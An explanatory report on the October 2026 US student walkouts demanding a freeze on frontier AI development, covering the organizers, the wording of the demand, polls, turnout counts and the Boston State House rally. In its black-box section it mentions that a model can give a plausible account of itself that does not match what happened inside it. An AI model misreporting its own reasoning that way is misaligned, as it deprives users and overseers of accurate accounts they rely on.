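# College student walkouts for an AI freeze, October 20, 2026

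## What the students demanded and what led to the protest

On Tuesday, October 20, 2026, students at colleges across the United States left class to demand a freeze on the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Irreplaceable, an advocacy group launched that August, sponsored the protest nationally, and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that it reached 50 US cities and college campuses. Students took part at Northeastern University and other colleges in the Boston area, at Colorado School of Mines, in Denver and Fort Collins, and at Florida Agricultural and Mechanical University (FAMU). Some rallies had little connection to a campus, such as one in San Francisco, where about two dozen activists gathered outside the office of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

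In a walkout, students leave class together at an announced time, usually to join a rally. The meaning of the demand depends on how "frontier AI" and "superintelligence" are defined. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, along with the work of building more capable systems. In the United States, a few companies do most of that work, including OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Superintelligence would be AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it, but some people inside the industry accuse the leading companies of racing toward it.

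Developing a model means designing, training and testing it. Deployment means putting the finished model to use in a workplace, a school or a public agency. If every company stopped training new models tomorrow, deployment could continue. An employer could still give a junior copywriter's work to a chatbot already on the market, and a police department could still buy software that searches camera footage. The two overlap in one respect, because AI companies use their finished models to help build the next ones.

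### The wording of the demand

*National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the Irreplaceable web page where people signed up for the protest, makes the demand "Freeze AI Now," which is also the name of the group's petition. Irreplaceable says it is time for "the people to determine the future of AI, not big tech CEOs," and that its supporters will not give up their careers, backyards (presumably a reference to data centers), privacy or lives for the sake of AI profit. It accuses the companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and surveilling communities.

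A slogan this short leaves open which systems would stop, for how long, and who could lift the freeze. Local groups and reporters filled in some of that, in different ways:

- Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) gave the demand as a national freeze on AI development, plus greater public participation in decisions about building and regulating the technology.
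- At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the invitation to an October 13 workshop, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), asked people to help organize a walkout for a pause in AI development "until a plan is established for safety, public oversight, and shared benefits."
- KQED described a pause on development so that the public and Congress could set guardrails for both the development and the use of AI.
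- News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026), covering a protest by dozens of students at the State University of New York at Purchase, used the phrase "AI freeze."

The demand for a freeze on "AI development" fits the warnings Irreplaceable chose for its walkout page much better if it means a freeze on frontier AI, which would affect a handful of companies and their largest projects. Nearly all of those warnings are about a race between AI companies or the loss of human control. A literal freeze on AI development would also stop an engineering student from training a small image classifier for a class and a hospital group from building a tool to read X-rays. It's doubtful that many people at the rallies wanted to stop either.

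Two months earlier, in late August, Irreplaceable had itself used narrower wording. It promised supporters "a say," "a stake" and "a slowdown," and explained the slowdown as preventing the development of AI systems that pose existential risks, which usually means risks of human extinction or of a collapse with no recovery. Most of the AI industry could carry on as before under that wording. Somebody would have to decide which systems are that dangerous, ideally before anyone trains them, and that is a hard technical question.

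The versions also differ on what would end the freeze. KQED's account ties it to guardrails, so a law from Congress might be enough. The MIT wording sets a higher bar because "shared benefits" is an economic condition. A company could pass every safety test and still not meet it, and the wording includes no test for when benefits count as shared.

Only KQED's version of the demand clearly covers the use of AI as well as its development. Yet much of what Irreplaceable complains about on the walkout page, particularly lost jobs and surveillance, comes from models that employers and agencies can already buy. A freeze on development would leave those models available. It might still prevent future job losses, since a stronger model could take over tasks that today's models can't, but it wouldn't address the losses people are angry about now.

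The demand was probably bound to be somewhat loose. Irreplaceable's listed partners included National Nurses United, a union, and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and groups this different could agree on a slogan much more easily than on a bill. Irreplaceable cited the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s as its model. Most versions of the demand include a halt to the development of more powerful AI until there are rules and public oversight, and that seems the fairest reading of "AI freeze."

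### Why the call came in the fall of 2026

Irreplaceable originally planned a slow campaign, which it laid out in *Our Plan*. The group would build a base of supporters in 2026 and a coalition in 2027, then press candidates during the 2028 election. In 2029 it would push a new president and Congress to act within their first hundred days, with binding rules enacted by January 1, 2030. The plan did not include a walkout, but by mid-October 2026 the group was telling students to leave class and demand an immediate freeze.

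Pressure for a slowdown had been growing inside the industry. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the petition urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and that no single company was in a position to slow down alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced the text and counted 1,224 signatures, with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and the signatories worried that AI's capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

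The July letter's signatories still worked at the companies, and they asked in careful terms for the means to slow down. The warnings of early September were blunter. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced a resignation from Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, in words that Irreplaceable later reproduced on the walkout page, and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." "Self-improving" refers to the feedback loop that the July signatories feared.

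On the same day, Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Hubinger estimated the probability: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Irreplaceable lists Hubinger's job as head of alignment stress-testing. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and stress-testing means looking for ways that effort fails.

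Hubinger also held that current models are low-risk, according to *AISN #81* (September 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization. Irreplaceable's quotation leaves this out. This view is compatible with a chance of extinction above 10% within ten years, but only if nearly all of the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet. That is a reason to stop frontier development, but it doesn't support the idea that the chatbots already in offices and classrooms are about to kill anyone.

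A figure like 10% is one person's judgment. There is no record of past cases from which to calculate it, and an equally well-informed colleague might give a much lower number. But Hubinger's job was to look for failures in a leading company's safety work, and Coxon gave up a position at that company in order to speak. A skeptic can answer that talk of world-ending power also advertises the product. That suspicion seems fair when a chief executive is talking, but weaker when the speaker has just quit.

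Others followed within days. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher with five years at OpenAI, wrote on September 10 that AI "might kill everyone and we need to slow down." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace on September 12. On September 14, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that losing control of the future to AI was one of two outcomes people must avoid. Six of the seven quotations on Irreplaceable's walkout page date from September 8 to 14, and five of the seven come from people who worked at OpenAI or Anthropic at the time or had just left.

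Irreplaceable soon began using such statements to recruit. By September 22 it had an online sign-up form, *Does This AI Researcher's Warning Worry You?* (2026), which focused on an unnamed Anthropic researcher who had called the prospect of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade "frighteningly real." The form asked visitors whether hearing this made them more worried about where AI is headed. That evening it had 122 signatures toward a goal of 5,000.

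Judging by the order of events, the September warnings probably turned a four-year campaign for regulation into a call for an immediate freeze. They explain less about why students joined the walkouts. Irreplaceable's earlier plan already mentioned anger over layoffs, electric bills, data centers and the effects of AI on children. None of these concerns depends on Hubinger's estimate, so a student could have walked out over the job market while thinking the extinction warnings were overblown.

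### What the public thinks about slowing AI

National polls from the same weeks found broad support for slowing AI down and much less for stopping it. The closest match to the protesters' demand is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. The poll asked adults which of four options came closest to their thinking about what US AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated," and 47 percent wanted the companies to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had reported the same preference for slowing down over stopping from its own poll on September 18.

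Safety rules are more popular than either. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86 percent supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9 percent opposed it. Respondents' priorities differed somewhat from those in the September warnings. When asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents doing harm on their own.

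Support was higher in a poll that presented a pause as part of a bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters on a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development until a regulator exists and to ban superintelligence, and that over two-thirds supported it. Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap between this result and Quinnipiac's 30 percent. The bill combines a pause with new rules and a ban on something that sounds frightening, whereas Quinnipiac's respondents could choose a slowdown instead of a halt.

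Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. The survey ran from September 24 to 28 and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It asked only whether AI in the United States is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Sixty-four percent said too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, and 8 percent said too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 27 percent thought the pace was about right. People who think AI is developing too quickly do not necessarily want a freeze, so the 64 percent is better read as an upper limit on sympathy for the walkouts than as a measure of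 support.

Young adults apparently did not feel more strongly than older people about the speed of AI. An Economist/YouGov poll conducted from May 29 to June 1 found that 65 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, with majorities in every age group (YouGov, 2026). But 28 percent of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 percent of older people. The poll predates the September warnings, and adults under 45 are a poor stand-in for college students.

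Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed adults from June 22 to 28 and found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Most of the rise among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years, but concern among adults under 30 was still climbing in 2026.

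## How the campus walkouts were organised and counted

Irreplaceable left most of the local work to volunteers and partner groups. Its walkout page changed substantially in the week before the walkouts, and the versions from October 14 and October 16 show fairly clearly how the organising stood on those dates.

### From a national call to a local rally

Campaigners often call this method distributed organizing. A national group supplies a date, a slogan and a website, and local people supply the events. For the October walkout there were roughly five steps:

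1. Irreplaceable announced the date and asked people to commit to it. On October 14, Irreplaceable gave visitors two buttons, one for joining the walkout and one for signing the "Freeze AI Now" petition. The petition's web address includes the digits 202609, so the group probably created it in September.
2. Partner groups lent their names and, presumably, passed the call on to their own members.
3. Volunteers offered to host. By October 16 Irreplaceable had put a "Host a new walkout" button near the top of the page. It led to a form on Mobilize, an online service that US campaigns use to list events and sign people up for them.
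4. Irreplaceable put the sites on a public map, with a list by state below it.
5. Hosts and local groups chose a spot, found speakers and tried to get people out of class. In Boston a state group, the Massachusetts AI Action Network, sponsored the rally, and organizers at MIT had used a workshop a week earlier to ask for volunteers.

Six days before the protest, Irreplaceable was still confirming sites, and it promised to tell people the nearest one once they signed up. People could therefore sign up before a walkout near them was confirmed. Anyone who pressed the host button on October 16 had four days to settle on a place and a time. That's enough to gather a few dozen friends and classmates on a campus lawn, but very little for organising a large rally unless a club or local group is already active there.

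Local people ran the events, so they could describe the demand in their own words. This probably explains much of the variation in what groups meant by a freeze.

The day could have been useful to the organizers even if few students left class. Irreplaceable's plan for 2026 was to "build the base," and worried students' phone numbers would help with that. People who sign up for texts on the group's home page agree to receive news, voter contact and requests for donations.

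### Who founded Irreplaceable, and what it wants

Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions founded Irreplaceable, KQED reported. Alexander McCoy, a political strategist who had earlier campaigned to end the war in Afghanistan, also claims to have helped found it. McCoy describes the group as the successor to Humans First, an AI campaign group where McCoy was the founding head of the left coalition.

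Humans First also had a conservative wing. Its chair was Amy Kremer, a longtime conservative activist and Trump supporter. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Kremer helped organize the January 6 rally in Washington and later set out to mobilize conservatives against AI companies. Irreplaceable looks more like a project of the left, although McCoy's slogan is "This is not left versus right. It's bottom versus top." Irreplaceable collects donations through ActBlue, a payment service for Democratic candidates and progressive groups. Most of the partners it listed for the walkout were on the left, and none is obviously conservative.

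It is unclear who funds Irreplaceable. The group calls itself "people-powered" and asks for donations, but its home page names no funders. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced Humans First to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long interested in AI risk, and cited an estimate that the movement had spent $5.9 billion over six years. The estimate came from the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" group critical of the movement, and covers grants, lobbying and various political causes. It is not evidence of the budget of Irreplaceable, which launched in August. Public filings won't settle the question soon, because a US nonprofit that started in August 2026 would normally file its first annual return in 2027, and the public version usually omits donors' names.

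Of Irreplaceable's three aims, only the slowdown is about AI development. A "say" means that ordinary Americans, rather than companies, decide how and where AI is used, which is mostly a matter of deployment. A "stake" means an economy that works for everyone, not just AI companies and their executives.

Irreplaceable's careers form describes the slowdown as preventing "superintelligence that poses existential risks," which is narrower than the wording on its home page. The group does not oppose AI as such, and says on its home page that it looks forward to AI that speeds up science and expands creativity.

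### The partner groups and their causes

Irreplaceable listed 18 partners on October 14 and 22 two days later. At least five of the 22 work mainly with students or young people. The Sunrise Movement and the Campus Climate Network came from climate activism, while Gen-Z for Change, Voters of Tomorrow and Blue Future came from youth politics and elections. Schools Drop ICE added immigration enforcement as an issue (ICE is US Immigration and Customs Enforcement). The clearest labor partner was National Nurses United. Other partners included Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen and the environmental group Food & Water Watch.

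Sunrise, a youth-led climate group, had already expanded beyond climate before it joined the AI protest. Bravender (2025) reported in *Climate group broadens its scope* that it was doing so in response to the Trump administration and had promised to resist by "refusing to cooperate with the status quo." Leaving class is a mild form of that refusal. Climate activists also object to AI because data centers use a lot of electricity and water.

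Only a few partners work mainly on AI. One is Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026 and Jon Warnow took over on August 10. Its guiding goal, according to *Announcing Humans in Control*, is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. That goal is much closer to the September warnings than to the usual demands of a nurses' union or an immigration campaign.

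McCoy had argued for this kind of alliance before Irreplaceable existed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* made the case that everyday worries about job loss, cyberattacks and surveillance could get existential risk onto the political agenda. "These are the things that people are feeling right now," McCoy said there, adding that this doesn't mean they "don't believe in Skynet," the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. The approach seems reasonable, since politicians tend to respond to what voters already care about.

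The partner list also shows little about how much each group did. One might have emailed every campus chapter while another only lent its logo. The Campus Climate Network, which presumably had more direct contact with student organizers than many partners, joined the list between October 14 and October 16, less than a week before the walkouts.

### What the list of sites can prove

The October 16 list had 22 sites in 12 states and Washington, DC. Nineteen were campuses, and the other three were community walkouts in Leesburg, Georgia; New Orleans; and Portland, Maine. Massachusetts had five of the campuses and Maryland had four, together almost half the total. Irreplaceable had written "Details coming soon" beside every site, and every sign-up link led to the same form for the same event.

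This is fair evidence that, four days ahead, somebody was planning a walkout at those places, or at least hoping for one. It doesn't prove that any walkout happened, and it can't be used to estimate turnout. The shared form makes it hard to divide the sign-ups by campus, unless it had a field for that.

The October 16 list also had no sites in Colorado, Florida, New York or California, although people protested in all four states on October 20. Hosts may have registered after that date, or local groups may have organized without the national form. Anyone who used the list as a record of the day would miss FAMU, Colorado School of Mines and SUNY Purchase, and wrongly include any campus where the planned event did not take place.

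### Where the figure of 50 comes from

Some descriptions of the protest place it in more than 50 cities. The closest published figure is KQED's "50 U.S. cities and college campuses," a weaker claim because it mixes cities with campuses and doesn't go above 50. KQED gave no source for the number. It was probably the organizers' own total, since a San Francisco newsroom could hardly have checked 50 events across the country that day.

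Mixing cities and campuses matters because one city can contain several campuses. The 22 sites on the October 16 list were in 19 cities and towns, with three in Boston and two in Baltimore. One crowd can also be counted several times. Boston 25 News reported before the protest that organizers expected students from seven universities and colleges at a single rally outside the Massachusetts State House. Someone adding up the national total of "cities and college campuses" could count that rally as one city, as seven campuses, or as both, for a total of eight, though nothing indicates that anyone did.

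| Number | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sites | Irreplaceable, October 16 | Planned events without details |
| "Several" events in major cities | Organizers, via Boston 25 News, October 18 | Planned events |
| 50 cities and campuses | KQED, October 20 | A national total of unstated origin, probably the organizers' |
| Dozens of students | News 12, October 20 | Reported attendance at SUNY Purchase |
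| About two dozen protesters | KQED, October 20 | Reported attendance outside OpenAI's office |

Only the figures for SUNY Purchase and San Francisco measure attendance. The "dozens" at Purchase could mean 30 people or 90. Purchase has only a few thousand students, so either number would be noticeable on campus but a small share of the student body. News 12 reported that the Purchase students came from different majors. Ryan Dolinsky, a senior studying math, computer science and social sciences, worried about AI replacing coding and other entry-level jobs. Another senior, Zoe Marks, complained that people now need AI to write even a basic essay. News 12 also reported a walkout at Fordham University, where the freshman Quincy Aust called AI dangerous and unregulated, but gave no separate attendance figure for it. None of the three students mentioned extinction or superintelligence in the remarks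 that News 12 published.

Jeremy Ornstein of Irreplaceable led the San Francisco rally, which was not a campus event, and Max Blair of Stop the AI Race, one of the partner groups, also spoke. One sign read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and another "Water For People, Not Data Centers." Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, also reported about two dozen protesters at a September 17 rally outside a large technology conference. The San Francisco crowd apparently didn't grow after a month of increasing publicity and with 22 listed partners, although the conference may have increased the September turnout.

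Neither Irreplaceable nor any news outlet seems to have published a national head count. If there were fifty events with 25 to 100 people at each, the total would be between 1,250 and 5,000, but this is little better than a guess. A few large city rallies could push the total well above that range, while events that attracted no reporters were probably smaller than those that did.

A reader who knows only how many schools joined a walkout can easily overestimate the crowd at its main demonstration. In an earlier protest, on September 4, students from more than 200 Colorado high schools walked out against federal immigration enforcement, according to News From The States' *Colorado high school students participate in statewide walkout to protest ICE* (2026). Hundreds gathered at the larger demonstration in a Denver park, though many others may have protested at their own schools.

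Irreplaceable took the nuclear freeze campaign as its model. The group reminded supporters that one million people filled Central Park on June 12, 1982, and told them, "They walked out in 1982. Now it's our turn." June 12 was a Saturday that year, so the demonstrators had no classes to leave. They also gathered in one place, where reporters could see the size of the crowd.

Later totals should leave out the New Mexico walkout of October 27, which could easily be confused with this one. Hendricks (2026) reported in *Power down* that students across that state left class to demand that lawmakers stop fast-tracking AI data centers, and that protesters marched from the University of New Mexico to Senator Martin Heinrich's office in Albuquerque. They objected to the water, power and land that data centers use, and a state could meet their demand without any company pausing work on a new model.

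## The walkouts at Northeastern and other Boston-area colleges

The Boston organizers planned a single rally for students from several colleges, to be held on the steps of the Massachusetts State House from 1 to 3 p.m. Boston is therefore a useful check on the national totals, because readers can compare the number of colleges involved with the size of one crowd.

### Recruiting at MIT and in the city

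Some of the preparation took place at MIT. The university's Office of Religious, Spiritual, and Ethical Life scheduled a lunchtime session of *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* for September 25, on what Massachusetts should do about AI. It covered three campaigns:

- Passing Amendment 471, a state measure that the organizers said had the strongest AI regulation language in the country.
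- Demanding transparency and citizen oversight after Governor Maura Healey rolled out ChatGPT across the state's executive branch in February 2026.
- Getting Representative Lori Trahan to drop a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years.

None of these is a freeze. Someone could support all three and still want OpenAI to carry on training new models.

The organizers also claimed that action by just 3.5 percent of a population has "always led to serious political change," which overstates the evidence. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth drew the figure from campaigns to topple governments or win independence, which are very different from a campaign for regulation, and has since pointed out exceptions. In Massachusetts, 3.5 percent would be roughly 250,000 people.

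By October 13 the series had moved on to national action. That evening's session, from 6 to 7:30 p.m., covered AI's effects on labor, democracy and inequality, and the organizers asked participants to help with the walkout a week later. The same MIT office probably ran it, since the two sessions share a title. The sign-up form for *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* had options for undergraduates, graduate students, postdocs, staff, faculty and guests. It also asked whether people wanted to join "our action network" on an ongoing basis, possibly in a leadership role. This is good evidence that the organizers were trying to recruit people, but not of how many came or whether any of them went on to organize anything.

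The "action network" on the form may have been the Massachusetts AI Action Network, which sponsored the Boston rally. That group seems to be small. Under the name MA AI Action, with the same web address, it advertised a one-hour workshop at the Boston Public Library to define a vision for AI and decide on next steps. The listing showed four people going, though others may have signed up later. At a second meetup, in Cambridge, participants were to learn about current AI regulation and then write to and call their representatives.

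Both meetups promoted democratic, accountable AI policy that serves everyone, which is closer to Irreplaceable's "say" than to its "slowdown." The Boston sponsor and the MIT series had apparently been concerned with public control of AI more generally before the national walkout provided a date and a simpler slogan.

### The "black box" complaint

The day before the rally, *‘It’s a black box’* (Adame, 2026), a report for GBH, Boston's public broadcaster, said that local students and professors planned to walk out to raise awareness of the risks AI poses to their community, lives and jobs. "Black box" is a common complaint about generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request.

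A chatbot's answers come from a network of billions of adjustable numbers, not from rules that engineers wrote. The engineers have the network predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, and an automatic procedure changes the numbers slightly to make each prediction better. Further training pushes the model toward answers that people or automated checks rate highly. The developers can inspect every number, but they can't read the numbers as they would ordinary program code. If the model gives a bad answer, they can repeat all the arithmetic without finding a reason that a person would recognize.

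A UMass handout on AI in schools says that "it's not entirely clear how these models make the decisions they do" and that even OpenAI's Sam Altman does not fully understand how ChatGPT works. Researchers have had some success in linking particular behaviors to patterns inside a model. Asking the chatbot to explain itself is of limited help, since a model can give a plausible account that doesn't match what happened inside it.

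People also use "black box" to complain about secrecy. A company may know what data it used or which safety tests a model failed, and not tell anyone. If the problem is instead that nobody understands the models, a freeze on frontier AI might help by giving researchers time to catch up, although somebody would still have to fund and do the research. Secrecy is easier to fix, because a law could require companies to publish the information while development continued.

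Neither remedy would do much for a job applicant whom an AI system rejects today. A right to have a human review the decision would help more.

### Leaving Northeastern and the other campuses

Organizers told Boston 25 News that they expected students from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, Boston University, Wellesley, UMass and Tufts. They said professors, workers and other residents would join the students at the State House.

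Taking part was much easier for some students than others. Northeastern is about two miles from the State House, a short subway ride. Wellesley is roughly 15 miles away, so a student there would have needed most of the afternoon. "UMass" presumably meant the Boston campus of the University of Massachusetts, since the main campus in Amherst is about 90 miles west.

It is unclear how many students left class at any of the seven. Organizers later counted ten participating campuses in Boston, and Northeastern is very likely one of them because it is a large university in the city and was already on their list. This is decent evidence that some Northeastern students took part, but there could have been 5 or 50. The evidence for MIT is slightly stronger because of the recruiting there. For Harvard, Boston University, Wellesley, UMass and Tufts, the evidence is mainly what organizers expected two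 days beforehand.

Even a careful observer would have had trouble counting the people who walked out. Students heading for an off-campus rally can leave in ones and twos, and some would have had no class on a Tuesday afternoon. A count at the State House would include students without class as well as those who had walked out.

Northeastern's students have a particular reason to think about AI and entry-level work. The university is known for its co-op program, in which students alternate between classes and months of full-time work, so many have been through hiring and seen how employers use AI well before they graduate. For students on co-op that October, joining the walkout would have meant leaving a job instead of a class, which was riskier.

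The university's president, Joseph Aoun, also expects AI to disrupt entry-level work, but he wants colleges to embrace the technology. *Aoun urges higher education institutions to embrace AI in Boston Globe op-ed* (Cooper, 2026) describes his February 10 article, "Students are AI natives. Why aren't their colleges?" Aoun saw the matter as urgent partly because AI looks increasingly likely to replace many of the entry-level positions that graduates take. He wanted colleges to build AI into their courses instead of discouraging it, and to offer more learning through experience. Northeastern had already done both, and it had an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose work a freeze would stop.

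A student at the rally could have agreed with that forecast. The disagreement is about whether colleges must adapt to the pace of AI or governments can change it. Aoun's advice makes sense for a university president, who has a good deal of power over the curriculum but none over what OpenAI trains next. It is less reassuring to a student who suspects that better courses won't help if there are fewer junior jobs.

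In June, Aoun told a summit in London that universities can lead in reaffirming "human-centrality," according to Northeastern Global News' *AI compels us to nurture our uniquely human qualities, says President Aoun* (2026). He spoke months before the walkout, so his remarks show the university's general position and were not a reply to the protesters.

Students elsewhere had already protested against AI that year. ThePrint, an Indian news site, described a demonstration at Columbia University in New York with posters reading "AI is a weapon" and "STOP AI SLOP." Worries about declining academic standards, surveillance and scarce jobs drove such protests. Brooklyn Tyner, a Columbia undergraduate, complained that AI pollutes the environment, spreads misinformation and will "take our jobs," and called ChatGPT a "cheating machine." The Boston organizers announced speakers on similar topics: jobs,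 the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety.

Protesters may well be a minority among students. ThePrint cited a Gallup and Lumina Foundation survey in which 57 percent of US college students said they used AI for coursework at least weekly. Rejecting AI altogether therefore seems unusual on campus, though students who use it don't necessarily oppose a freeze.

### The rally at the State House

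Ella Adams covered the rally for State House News Service, which reports on Massachusetts government. *Ralliers demand frontier AI freeze at Beacon Hill rally* (2026), in the Athol Daily News, described "dozens of people" calling on government to freeze frontier AI. The Daily Hampshire Gazette had published the same report on October 21, so the two papers count as one source.

The organizers counted more than 45 walkouts in 31 states, including the ten campuses in Boston. "Boston" probably means the wider area, since MIT and Wellesley, for example, are outside the city. If the ten campuses were part of the 45, about a fifth of the national total came from one rally. The organizers appear to have counted colleges separately even when their students attended the same rally, although the wording leaves some doubt.

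If "dozens" means between 30 and 90 people, all of them students, then ten campuses would have sent an average of three to nine each. The average was probably lower, because organizers had also invited professors, workers and local residents. Some students may have protested on their own campuses without making the trip, which would raise the total for the day.

Either way, this was a small turnout for Boston. The seven colleges that organizers named have well over 100,000 students between them, so a crowd of 90 would be less than one in a thousand. SUNY Purchase, which is much smaller, also drew "dozens" that day. Travel may explain part of the difference, since it's much easier to walk out onto your own campus than to cross a city.

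### Matt Bach's speech

Matt Bach, president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association, spoke from the State House steps with students on either side. The association is the state's largest teachers union, and its members include staff at public colleges as well as schoolteachers. Bach was fairly new to the job. In *New Mass. Teachers Association president lays out 'art and craft'*, Landes (2026) interviewed Bach as the incoming leader in July.

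Bach talked about education, which was not among the topics organizers had announced. "Our schools are not feeding troughs for AI investors," Bach told the crowd, according to Athol Daily News, adding that they are "held in common by us." Bach called on education workers to use their solidarity to win dignity, autonomy, academic freedom and good teaching. The union's demands were "educators, not ed tech," "schools, not screens" and "authentic, not artificial." "Ed tech" is educational technology, mostly software that companies sell to schools.

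Bach was especially scornful of "AI literacy," calling it code for "more ed tech subservience." The term usually means teaching students how AI works and how to use it sensibly. Bach's suspicion is reasonable when an AI company supplies the lessons, since the company gains if students get used to its product. But a teacher could also use such lessons to support Bach's case, by showing students how often chatbots make things up or when not to use them.

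Nearly all of these remarks concern deployment, which a freeze on development would not affect. Bach also said that "we need to go beyond guidelines and guardrails," but KQED's account of the national protest described guardrails as the purpose of the pause. Someone who wanted a freeze only until Congress passed good safety rules could have considered it a success even if it did nothing about Bach's complaint about schools.

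The union could act on that complaint more directly through its local branches, which negotiate contracts with school districts and public colleges. They could ask for limits on classroom AI or for a promise that software won't replace staff. This would be slow and vary by district, but it wouldn't depend on Congress or on an agreement between AI companies.

The State House was also a better place to make Bach's demands than to demand a freeze. Massachusetts helps pay for public schools and runs the agencies where Healey introduced ChatGPT, so legislators there could restrict how both use AI. They have much less power over model training in California. They could set conditions for companies that do business in Massachusetts, and a rally might influence the state's members of Congress, but a national freeze would have to come from Washington. Trahan's draft bill, which the September workshop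 at MIT opposed, would further limit the state's power over AI for three years.

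## The walkouts in Colorado and at Florida A and M University

Students took part at Colorado School of Mines, in Denver and in Fort Collins, but it is unclear when they gathered, who organized the events, how many people came or what they said about jobs, surveillance and education. The walkout at Florida A&M University is better documented because a Tallahassee television station covered it that evening. None of the four places was on Irreplaceable's national list of planned walkouts four days beforehand, so the list doesn't supply the missing details.

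### Colorado School of Mines

Mines, a public university in Golden, a small city about 15 miles west of Denver, specializes in engineering and applied science. Some of its students will go on to build AI systems, and many more will probably use them at work. Only the students' own statements could show why any of them joined the protest. A future engineer might fear losing work to AI, think the leading companies are reckless, or have come along with friends.

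By late August, Colorado School of Mines had chosen a group of "Faculty Champions" and a faculty advisory board for its AI@Mines program. Golden Today's *The Golden Roundup* (2026), a local news digest, carried the announcement, in which Mines staff wrote that preparing engineers and scientists now means preparing them for a world that AI increasingly shapes. On August 20, the school held a free online session about AI in its teaching (Colorado School of Mines, 2026). The invitation described training for teachers and students to use the tools "effectively, ethically and responsibly."

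Colorado School of Mines took nominations until September 9, about six weeks before the walkout, for a student team to help shape its approach to AI in education. Members would work with faculty, university leaders and industry partners, and report on how AI was affecting learning, career preparation and the future of engineering.

A team like this could be more useful than a rally to a student who thinks chatbots are spoiling a particular course, since the university controls its own courses. It offers much less to a student who wants OpenAI to stop training new models. The invitation also treats an "AI-enabled workforce" as a given and focuses on what students need to succeed in it. Someone who doubted that such a workforce is inevitable could still join and say so, but would be questioning the premise of the team's work.

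All of these plans came before October 20, so they are not a reply to the protesters. It is unclear whether Mines gave one.

### Denver and Fort Collins

"Denver" could mean a college campus or a rally elsewhere in the city. Three colleges share the Auraria campus near downtown: the University of Colorado Denver, Metropolitan State University of Denver and the Community College of Denver. If students met there and organizers counted colleges separately, as they apparently did in Boston, a single crowd could count as three campuses.

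Fort Collins, about 60 miles north of Denver, is home to Colorado State University, which has more than 30,000 students. A student walkout there would most likely have been at Colorado State, but the event could also have been a community rally, like the three on Irreplaceable's national list. The student newspapers, *The Rocky Mountain Collegian* at Colorado State and *The Oredigger* at Mines, are probably the best places to start checking.

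There is no head count, but other Colorado protests from the same year give a rough idea of ordinary and large turnouts in the state.

### What other Colorado protests suggest about scale

One comparison is a protest that the campus chapter of the Young Democratic Socialists of America organized at the University of Colorado in Boulder on March 27. Leading Fox (2026) reported in the student-run *CU Independent* that about 60 student protesters gathered on a cold afternoon. Students and faculty then marched around the campus, condemning recent actions by the university's administration. Signs read "Cancel The Contracts" and "Education Not Deportation."

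Only about 60 students came to the Boulder protest, in bad weather, even though they were criticizing their own administration rather than campaigning for a national freeze. That is a small share of a university with well over 30,000 students, though it is similar to the "dozens" at SUNY Purchase and in Boston. The October walkouts at Mines or in Fort Collins may have been about that size, but this is a guess from one earlier protest with different demands.

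The September 4 walkouts against immigration enforcement were far larger. Organizers said more than 200 schools took part, according to KUNC's *Colorado students across the state walk out of school to protest ICE* (2026). The schools ranged from Brush, on the eastern plains, to Grand Junction, near the Utah border. The Colorado Youth Coalition organized the walkouts. Bre Kennedy, a 16-year-old high school student in Aurora, had co-founded the student group earlier in the year.

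Kennedy said the Colorado walkout grew after an Instagram post about 20 schools that were taking part. The post got 200,000 views, students from other schools flooded the group with messages, and Kennedy connected them with the campaign. If the organizers' count is right, the number of schools rose about tenfold. Irreplaceable had a website, a sign-up system and 22 partner groups, yet organizers of the AI protest counted a little over 45 walkouts in 31 states. The teenagers in Colorado claimed more than four times as many schools in one state.

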